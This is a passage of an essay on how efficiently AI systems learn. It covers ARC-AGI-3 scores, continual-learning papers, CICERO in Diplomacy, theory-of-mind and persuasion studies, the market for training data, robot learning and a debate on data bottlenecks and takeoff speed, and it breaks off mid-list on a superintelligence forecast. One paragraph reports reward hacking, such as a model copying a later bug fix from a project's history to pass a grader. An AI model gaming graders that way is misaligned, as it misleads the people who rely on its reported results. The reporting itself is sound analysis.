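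At the launch in March 2026, the best published score was 0.37%, which the organisers revised to 0.50% in April. Inefficiency alone can't explain this. The organisers planned to stop a system once it had used five times as many actions as the person, and solving a level that slowly would still earn 4%. So the models failed to solve the great majority of levels. These are some of the later results:

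| Model | Standard test | With the provider's own context management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best at launch | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% took about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, which were published on the same day in September 2026, so the difference between them isn't progress over time. The two tests used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses older material when there is too much of it.

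Astra therefore seems to have been able to work out nearly all the games, but on the standard test it lost some of what it had worked out. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses built for this particular test. That distinction is sensible. When testers at Duke University gave Opus 4.6 a hand-built harness, it scored 97.1% on the game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the skill in that case came from the engineers.

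Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It described each game as a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. It needed less experience when it reasoned more. On the standard test, it scored 38.6% with medium reasoning and 62.7% with maximum reasoning. The maximum setting also cost less overall ($26,098 compared with $48,090) because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

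This is the best evidence so far that a trained model can match people at learning something new from little experience. It's harder to judge how new the games were, because developers knew the format from March onwards and could have trained their models on similar puzzles without ever seeing the hidden ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports on Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. In one game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Witness's creator thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of this type. The same doubt applies to Astra until someone tests it on types of games its developers couldn't have anticipated.

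### Learning that lasts

What a model works out during one of these games stays in its notes and its input. Its parameters don't change, so it starts the next session no more skilled than before unless someone supplies the notes. An employee who forgot everything overnight could do quite a lot with a good notebook, but reading notes about a job is a poor substitute for being good at it. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience, without losing earlier skills.

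The first difficulty is forgetting. A network uses the same parameters for many skills. If it trains only on medical questions, the algorithm changes the parameters to improve its medical answers, even if this makes its French worse, because the penalty measures only errors on medical questions. Pretraining mostly avoids this by mixing examples of all the skills together. Developers can mix old examples into later training too, but this takes more computation as the number of skills grows, and the original data may not be available.

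In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions that it could previously answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, its score fell by 89%. With a popular method that trains only a small set of added parameters, the score fell by 71%. The researchers' own method stores knowledge in a large number of separate memory slots and changes only the slots that the new facts use unusually heavily. With this method, the model learned the new facts equally well, and its score fell by 11%.

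Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on examples. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal attribute this to the model training on its own attempts, which keeps it close to its existing behaviour. Training on its own attempts also makes it hard for the model to discover anything very new.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Agrawal and others, 2026) tests a way to make in-context learning last. The model first sees a demonstration in its input, which makes it better at the task. The researchers then train the same model to behave that way without the demonstration. One model learned several skills in turn this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method can only be as good as the model's in-context learning, so if the model misunderstood a demonstration, it would be trained to repeat the mistake.

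In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues let a model write its own training data. The model read a passage, wrote out its implications, trained on what it had written and then answered questions without seeing the passage. It answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But it forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

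The second difficulty is that feedback is scarce in many jobs, as it is in diplomacy. People often change what they do after a single embarrassing error, because they can work out what caused it. A model can often do this too while the error is still in its input. It is much harder to make thousands of such lessons permanent, each from a single error and without damaging anything else, than to learn a few skills in a row. None of these experiments followed a model through anything close to a year of work.

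## How did machines come to handle social tasks?

Under the hypothesis, a general learner can start out bad at dealing with people, as long as it improves quickly once it has suitable data. Machines have gone from poor to good at several social tasks since about 2020. The improvement was quick in calendar time, but it took far more examples than a person gets.

### CICERO

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. Players need allies because one player's army can support another's, but promises aren't binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta, presented CICERO, the first program to play the game at human level while negotiating in English.

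Self-play worked for chess and Go, but it isn't enough for games with allies. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent beats on average. In a game with allies, copies of a program can settle on habits that work only with other copies. Meta's researchers had already seen this in Diplomacy. One of their self-play programs was superhuman at a two-player version, but a program trained the same way did badly in games with several people, even without any talking, because it didn't behave as human allies expected. More computation would not have fixed this, because the program lacked data about people.

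For CICERO, the researchers obtained 125,261 games from a Diplomacy website. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, with 12.9 million messages in total. Someone who played one game a day would need about 110 years to play that many. CICERO also has several separate parts:

1. A model trained on the human games predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation.
2. A planner adjusts these predictions by working out which moves would benefit each player, and then chooses CICERO's own move.
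3. A language model, pretrained on internet text and then trained on the players' messages, writes messages that fit the plan.
4. A set of filters discards messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give too much away.

In each round of planning, the planner gives a move $a$ a probability proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose the move, $Q(a)$ is how well it would turn out for the player, and $\lambda$ determines how closely the result has to follow human behaviour. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda = 0.1$, B's probability rises to 23%. With $\lambda = 0.02$, it rises to 94%. CICERO's self-play used a version of the same rule, so the program could improve on human play without drifting too far from it.

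Much of this engineering was specific to Diplomacy, and it clearly improved the language model's messages. Experts rated 21% of them as high quality when the model worked from the conversation alone, and 37% when it also received the board and the plan.

CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who weren't told that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An even split among seven players would give each 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

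### How much of it was talk?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) investigated whether CICERO won by talking or by strategy. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of CICERO, only three of which could send messages. The most useful kind of message, limited to the moves themselves, gained a copy about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count as points) than random messages from old games did, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. By comparison, playing as France rather than Russia gained a copy 2.8 centres.

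They then ran 24 games with people, who recorded their planned moves before each round of talks, which let the researchers detect when a message had changed someone's plan. People adopted 21.1% of the new moves that other people suggested to them, but only 10.9% of those that CICERO suggested. CICERO still won 20 of the games. That slightly overstates its advantage, because copies of CICERO filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. But CICERO was still better at strategy. As Austria, for example, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people.

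CICERO's persuasiveness is harder to compare with people's. The players knew that a program was taking part, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents it controlled. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of people's messages, although it broke its commitments less often than people did, according to the researchers' automatic check. The same suggestion might have worked better coming from a person. Even so, CICERO is much better evidence of strategic skill than of social skill.

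### Guessing what others believe

Language models later improved at a different social task, theory of mind, with much less special design. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. Children usually start to get this right at about four.

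*Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* cites tests of this kind in which early versions of GPT-3 solved 10% of the problems, GPT-3.5 solved 35%, and GPT-4 solved 90%. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than three years after the original GPT-3. The testers suggested that the ability emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the test before. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Kosinski (2024) had an assistant write forty new stories, of which GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But Ullman (2023) found that small changes could defeat GPT-3.5. In one standard story, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and naturally expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model failed to take into account that the person could now see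 the popcorn. It had apparently learned how such stories usually go. (It had also never seen a transparent bag, so it may have misunderstood the bag rather than the person.)

Scores continued to rise. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could make the necessary inference but was too cautious to commit to it. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) used questions about nested mental states, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 scored higher than adults on questions with six levels of nesting.

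People who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that an uninformed person will look there. GPT-5 avoided this mistake, correctly putting the chance at about zero, according to *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Newer models are also harder to fool with altered stories. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new variations on Ullman's changes for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, since his originals might by then have been in the training data. Models that reason at length before answering were more robust. The researchers think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer and have not gained a new kind of social reasoning, so this may be another case of elicitation.

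Some evidence suggests that models represent beliefs internally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models. The researchers could use the models' internal activity to identify what a character believed and, separately, what was true. This makes it less likely that the models rely only on the wording of familiar stories, but it doesn't prove that they use this information when they answer.

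### Acting on what others believe

A model can describe someone's beliefs correctly and then fail to account for them when it acts. Researchers call the ability to describe beliefs literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. Recent tests focus on functional theory of mind, and their results vary widely.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs without talking to them. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, a model could let him watch it go in, send him out of the room and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks. It was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants, but its success varied more than theirs with the story's setting, such as a hotel or a hospital.

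In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model tried to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a cook and the other a pilot, and the words are "oven", "runway", "tray" and "time". If they know each other's profession, "tray" is a sensible choice because it suits both. If only the cook knows the other's profession, and both are aware of this, they should choose "runway". If neither knows, they should choose the neutral word, "time".

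Gemini 3.1 Pro was right nearly every time in the first two situations, but it had trouble with the third unless told to think about what its partner knew. In the second situation, most of the other 13 models chose the right word together only 20–30% of the time, compared with about 6% for random choices. Most of these models were much smaller, so the gap is weak evidence about other leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had an advantage because it had generated the word lists and was playing with a copy of itself.

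The worst results come from *EnactToM* (2026), which puts several agents in a simulated house. Each agent sees different things, and they can exchange only a few messages. All seven leading models scored 0.0% on the hardest tasks. The scoring is strict because a model has to succeed on repeated attempts, and a failure could come from poor planning rather than from misunderstanding what others know. But models can often report a partner's beliefs when asked and still fail to act on them, so good scores on story-based tests are weak evidence that a model would work well with others.

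### Persuasion

Persuasion is a social skill with a fairly clear score, because researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The study later appeared in *Science*. It separated several possible sources of persuasiveness:

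| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Newer training by OpenAI of the same model, GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Imitating the most persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, no clear effect |
| Using information about the listener | 0.4 |

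The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Feedback on what worked therefore helped, unlike copying successful conversations. But the small model already had two-thirds of its final effect before any training in persuasion.

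*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, compared AI with skilled debaters. Members of the public had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with either a person or an AI, and weren't told which. The AIs were ordinary commercial models instructed to use facts and evidence. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

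| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Speed explains most of the AI's lead. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then coached the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI, and limited the AI to human speed and message length. Under those conditions, the two did equally well. Matching some of the best debaters in the world is still impressive, but the result suggests that the AI had won by making more points rather than by understanding its listener better. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive,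 whether or not the claims were accurate.

In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with people who had chatted about an unrelated topic, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6p more. The increase from talking to the AI was therefore about 3.2 times the increase from talking to canvassers. This ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

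The canvassers in the study of opinions had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The reward model's 56,283 conversations amount to fewer than six careers, whereas AlphaZero's chess training amounted to about 800. A little social practice can evidently teach a model a lot, at least if it has already learned from an enormous amount of text.

### What these tests leave out

The persuaders and their listeners were strangers. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A good manager or diplomat has to do more than persuade someone in one conversation. People learn to trust a colleague by seeing what he does when keeping a promise becomes inconvenient, and they learn how to work with him from months of shared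 mistakes. Even within a game, CICERO's planner considered how a message would affect the current turn but not how it would affect the relationship.

Text also leaves out tone, faces and silences, which people rely on to notice that a meeting is going badly. That loss may matter less for persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing. It probably matters more for calming an angry customer or deciding when to stop talking.

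Some data for these skills exist in novels, letters and memoirs, which describe long relationships in detail, and in companies' years of emails and recorded meetings. But most of the direct records are private, and they rarely include a measure of whether people came to trust each other. Even the persuasion transcripts are mostly unavailable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research, doesn't allow researchers to share them, partly because others could use them to train more persuasive models. A laboratory can pay thousands of strangers to chat for fifteen minutes, but new data on long working relationships would take years to collect.

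### A long build-up and a short final stage

The history of Diplomacy programs gives the hypothesis some support. A program that was superhuman against one opponent played badly with several people, and a later program that learned from human games played well. This is close to a test of giving a learner the data it lacked, but the researchers also changed the algorithm. Programs also seem to need less special design than before. CICERO needed a planner and a long list of filters, while the models that beat the debaters needed only a written instruction.

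The record fits a slow accumulation of human text followed by a short final stage of training better than it fits fast learning from a few examples. Theory-of-mind scores rose as developers trained larger models on more text, and most of a small Llama model's persuasiveness came from its general training. A four-year-old who passes the Sally-Anne false-belief test has heard only a tiny fraction of the words in these models' training text, but has also spent four years living with people.

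## What if the right data do not exist?

Records of long working relationships are mostly private, and many other skills are recorded even less. AI companies therefore pay people to make the missing data. This works, but it is slow and expensive, and people disagree about whether a better learning algorithm would make this data unnecessary.

### How companies add a skill

Suppose a developer wants a model to make good slides. The model needs somewhere to practise and feedback on its work. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a data vendor supplies both. The vendor's engineers build a copy of PowerPoint, called an environment, and consultants or designers write a scoring guide. The model practises in the copy by reinforcement learning, and a grader scores its slides against the guide. For programming, vendors buy companies' code along with its history of bugs and fixes,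 so the model can try to fix the same bugs.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, but a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost $300,000. The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails. Once it succeeds about 70% of the time, developers may replace the task with harder ones.

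Their main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find an engineer's later fix in the project's history and copy it. Making a grader that models can't exploit takes many revisions.

Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. If all of that went on tasks, it would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them. Mechanize, an environment vendor, estimates that training takes about $2,400 of computation per task, so even 500,000 tasks would need another $1.2 billion. The tasks would cover many skills, but a person learning office work needs far less practice.

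The market for expert training data has grown quickly. Mercor hires lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce and grade training data. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of this came from companies that make large general models. The Information also reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, now earns nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, and that a year earlier the figure was at most $10 million.

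These figures overstate how much expert work the companies buy. Sacra, a research firm, says contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue and earn more than $85 an hour on average. At those rates, the revenue from the first half of 2026 would pay for at most about 5 million hours, or roughly 5,000 people working full time.

Companies would need far fewer environments if practice at one task helped much with others. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, another data company, says in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that there is proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel mentions job advertisements for specialists who will turn old documents into polished Word files. A model that learned as people do would not need many such specialists.

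This is good evidence that today's models need data for each skill, but little evidence about what a better learner would need. The inefficiency may not matter much to the companies. Patel points out that they can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, whereas a person who needed as much training would reach retirement age before becoming useful. A company's models might therefore reach human level at many common jobs even if the company never finds a good general learner.

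### Learning to drive

Companies have had years to collect driving data. Patel estimates that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A 16-year-old has also spent roughly 80,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Even if all of that counts, Patel says, Waymo and Tesla needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving systems. That would be 80 million to 800 million hours of driving, or about 2 to 24 billion miles at 30 miles an hour.

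Patel doesn't give the companies' own figures, and the comparison probably exaggerates how much more data the machines need. A company may record far more driving than its system needs, since an hour on an empty motorway teaches very little. A company also has to show that its cars are safe, while a teenager can pass a driving test and still be a fairly dangerous driver. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to measure its cars' death rate, and that driving is for testing rather than learning. But even if 99% of the data were unnecessary for learning, the teenager would still have needed 10 to 100 times less.

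Driving also shows that people can create data for a skill machines had never practised, but it took a long time. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009.

### Teaching robots

A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Patel takes this as evidence that poor learning, rather than poor hardware, holds robots back. He adds that robots still can't do complex, open-ended work, even though companies have already collected millions of hours of demonstrations.

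Nobody had a reason to record this kind of data before, so companies are now producing it. Generalist AI has sent people thousands of wearable grippers to use for simple tasks like opening bags of chips. It wants 500,000 hours of recordings, according to The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* That is about six times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake. Another company offers to clean people's apartments for free if it can film the work.

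*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) measures how much such data helps. The researchers trained models on different amounts of robot data and first-person video, then tested them on 50 simulated tasks without training them in the simulator.

| Robot data | Human video | Average success | Tasks with any success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,005 hours | None | 2.80% | 8 |
| 14,618 hours | None | 11.48% | 18 |
| 14,618 hours | 15,901 hours | 13.16% | 19 |
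| 14,618 hours | 45,938 hours | 13.94% | 22 |

More data clearly helped, but it is hard to tell how much would be enough. Each doubling of the robot data raised the success rate by about three percentage points on average. If that continued, reaching 50% would take about 100 million hours of data. But each doubling also multiplied the success rate by about 1.6, and if that continued instead, about 120,000 hours would be enough. The human video was much less useful per hour, although it is also cheaper to collect.

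Other robot models have managed new tasks with very little data for those tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's model folded laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry-folding data. It also used kitchen appliances that were new to it. Live in the Future, a technology site, says that the model cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, although its training data included only two episodes with an air fryer and neither involved cooking. Physical Intelligence says that a robot can get better at tasks that require precision by practicing for a few hours. These are the company's own results, and it presumably chose impressive examples.

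General models have also become surprisingly good at controlling robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts on a test called RoboDojo. *META-Robot* (2026) reports that Astra scored 45% on another test, compared with about 32% for the best earlier model.

A single demonstration can make a large difference. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested Astra on five tasks with a real robot, making five attempts at each. Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts without a demonstration and in 80% after one demonstration of a similar task. It could already pick things up and put them down, so all of the improvement came from the four harder tasks, where it went from 5 successes in 20 attempts to 15.

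*JustRUA* (2026) gives an example of what Astra can learn from a demonstration. In one task, a robot has to flip a tile and add it to a row, which a single arm can't do. Without a demonstration, Astra never passed the tile to the other arm. It did so after reading a text record of a successful attempt, even though the record contained only coordinates and no mention of a handover.

These trials are small, and Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of other data. Still, they suggest that learning a new physical task sometimes requires only one example, though somebody has to be able to provide it.

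### No record of the work itself

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that most work has no such example. He disputes the idea that AI could automate AI research inside a data centre and soon afterwards be better than people at everything. He thinks AI gets good at what it can practise, and that companies lack the data to let it practise most things.

Programming is an exception because programmers leave the work itself behind, often with a record of every change. In most other jobs, people leave behind descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Plenty of articles explain how to raise money from investors or negotiate with an armed group, but there are hardly any complete records of people doing either.

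He doesn't think better sample efficiency would solve this. A learner that is 1,000 times more efficient can learn as much from 100 hours of relevant experience as an ordinary one learns from 100,000 hours, but it still needs some relevant experience to learn from.

Reed also gives two reasons why simulation won't make up for the missing data. The first is that an AI can't tell whether its simulated practice is making it better at the real task. He says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. The problem should be worse for skills that nobody knows how to grade. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

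The other reason is that some of the information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it to them, and a simulator can't contain preferences that people haven't revealed. Reed attributes this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also gives the example of playing the board game *Twilight Imperium*. He spends weeks preparing for each game, but his plans are usually worthless within minutes because the other players don't do what he expected.

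Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed hold a similar view. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

Reed's argument is strong for today's models but weaker for a learner that resembles a person. People also start new jobs without direct experience. Nobody can practise being president of the United States before taking office, but a former governor has done many related things. How much relevant data exists therefore depends on how well the learner generalises. A learner that generalises well could learn something about negotiating with an armed group from labour disputes, memoirs and ordinary arguments.

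The point about unrevealed preferences also matters less for reaching human level than for going far beyond it. A human entrepreneur doesn't know what customers want either, and has to find out by trying things. A machine could match him by finding out equally quickly. But, as Reed expects, it would have to do this in the market rather than in a data centre. He thinks superintelligence is possible but will require a long and expensive process of putting AI to work throughout the economy.

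### What an apprentice sees

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, responds to this kind of objection. It distinguishes three things a company might lack. The company may need more of the kind of data it already has, or higher-quality data, such as solutions by better mathematicians. Or it may lack coverage, meaning that a skill is missing from the data altogether. For example, a company might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built one. Reed's objection is mainly about coverage.

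Forethought accepts that today's algorithms would need huge amounts of data for every job. But it expects companies to automate AI research first, since they can watch that work closely and collect whatever data it requires. The automated researchers would then find a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. Such a learner would need only as much data about a job as an apprentice gets, and the data could be just as messy.

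The automated researchers would develop this algorithm mostly on digital tasks, so it might not work for nursing or sales. Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer well even though trained models don't. Its examples are AlphaZero, the human brain and the Transformer, which now works for sound and robot control as well as text. Developers can also check for transfer as they go, for example by developing an algorithm on programming and mathematics and then testing how well it learns accounting software or an online game.

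These examples show that one algorithm can work in many domains, but not that it will learn equally efficiently in all of them. Robot models that use Transformers still need far more practice than people do. An algorithm whose inductive bias suits programming might still need a million examples to learn to calm an angry patient. Testing it on varied digital tasks would reduce this risk, but most of those tasks would have clear scores and quick feedback, which many jobs lack.

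### Three hundred years in four months

Forethought thinks that people could collect the necessary data quickly. If 1,000 people in a given job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, this would produce 300 years of experience. The sum is about right:

$$1{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{3}\text{ year} \approx 333 \text{ years}.$$

This counts calendar time, including nights and weekends. At 40 hours a week for 17 weeks, each person would record 680 hours of work, and all 1,000 people together would record 680,000. That is still as much as eight or nine people work in their careers, and far more than any apprentice sees.

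The cost wouldn't be prohibitive. At $85 an hour, 680,000 hours would cost about $58 million, and doing the same for 1,000 jobs would cost $58 billion. People might agree to wear a camera at their existing jobs for much less. By comparison, Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in 2026 to start a data company, expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on collecting data, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*.

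But four months of recordings from 1,000 people wouldn't provide the same information as 300 years of recordings from one person. All the recordings would cover the same four months, so none would show an architect designing a building and then discovering three years later that the roof leaks. Researchers could partly solve this by recording projects at different stages, but they would still need to connect early decisions to later results.

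Ho also points out that a recording shows what an expert did, but not whether something else would have worked better. An apprentice can ask the expert or try the alternative. A learner that only watched recordings would have to infer the expert's reasons, and would probably need practice of its own before it could be trusted with the job.

Reed grants that an AI company could collect the data by hiring workers to wear cameras, or even by building its own factories. He thinks this would be expensive and would still tie progress to the speed of the real economy. He and Forethought agree that the data could be collected, but disagree about how long it would take and how much would be enough.

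### Will firms share?

Forethought admits that organisations might refuse to cooperate. Many companies' private data gives them an advantage over competitors. If they shared it, an AI company could sell what it learned to everyone else. AI companies already have to promise many business customers never to train on the customers' data.

Forethought expects that high enough prices would persuade some reluctant companies to share their data. A company could also let an AI learn from its data on condition that the resulting model works only for that company. That would protect the company's advantage, but the AI would learn more slowly because it couldn't pool data from many firms.

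Companies could fail to agree on a deal to sell their data even if it would benefit all of them. Forethought imagines a bread company, a butter company and a cheese company that each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9 a year. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third would get $4 of that because it controlled the only scarce resource left. Each company would therefore rather be the only one to hold out than sell and get an equal $3 share of the $9. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. It also mentions other possible obstacles, including distrust, legal restrictions and resistance from employees who don't want to train their own replacements.

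AI companies have found a partial way around such refusals. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (Zeff, 2025) describes how they pay former senior employees of banks, consultancies and law firms for their knowledge of the industry. These people can explain how a merger works and write realistic exercises about one, but they can't legally bring the firm's files with them, so much of the detail of real cases remains private.

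### When there is nothing to read

Forethought's plan depends on AI first becoming very good at AI research, and Forethought concedes another difficulty with this step. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of articles, answers and programs that use it. If AI invented something equally important, no such literature would exist. A model might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on those it had just invented.

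An AI could write about its own discoveries, but a few papers wouldn't be enough to train a model that needs many examples. The AI would have to generate a large and varied collection of material for each new technique. Forethought calls this extra work a "paradigm tax". It thinks the tax would slow progress without stopping it, and would disappear once AI learned as efficiently as people.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a more serious possibility. Good research requires judgement about which ideas are promising, and researchers must keep updating it as their field changes. If AI can't do this without human-level sample efficiency, an efficient learner may be needed before AI can automate the research that was supposed to produce one. Forethought's partial answer is that AI could make up for poor judgement with constant testing, long reasoning and sheer numbers, while people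 kept doing the parts that have little data. This might work, but the argument would then depend on AI overcoming its lack of data in at least one difficult field before the efficient learner exists.

### What would settle it

Reed and Forethought agree that current models need a lot of data for each skill, and that no AI will master most jobs without information from the real world. Their main factual disagreement is whether researchers could use digital tasks to develop a learner that could then learn ordinary jobs from a few months of data. Forethought thinks this is likely. Reed doubts that researchers could even tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on.

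In a direct test, researchers would take an algorithm they had developed only on programming, mathematics and games, and stop changing it. They would then give it several jobs that no developer had prepared it for, such as assessing insurance claims, scheduling hospital staff and buying stock for a shop. In each job it would get the manuals, a few months of watching and some supervised practice, as a human trainee does. The employers would compare it with human trainees over the following year.

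If it did about as well in most of the jobs, Forethought would be right about transfer. If it handled the routine work but did badly whenever customers or suppliers reacted in new ways, that would support Reed's view that recordings and simulations leave out something essential. If it couldn't learn even the routine work, the researchers might not have found a good enough algorithm, and the disagreement would remain.

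Nobody has an algorithm good enough to make this test worthwhile, but data vendors could provide earlier evidence. The number of tasks a model needs for each additional skill would be more informative than vendors' total sales, which could rise either because models generalise badly or because each purchase becomes more profitable for the buyer. If the hundredth kind of office work took almost as many tasks as the tenth, models would still be learning jobs one at a time. If it took only a few, much of the data that Reed considers missing might be unnecessary.

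## How fast would a more efficient learner reach human level?

Researchers who found a much more efficient learning algorithm would still have to turn it into a capable system. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from clearly below human ability to far above it. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasts of its length rely on arguments and comparisons with other technologies. "Quickly" here refers to calendar time, which partly depends on how much computation the learner needs.

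### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes gives one of the shortest estimates. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that a new kind of learner will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most about two years. By superintelligent he means much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field, which is well past human level. His forecast has five steps:

1. The learner looks useless for most of its development. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human text. Byrnes's learner doesn't imitate in that way, so it has to work its way up from nothing, as AlphaZero did. It also gets little money or attention until it can do something that language models can't.
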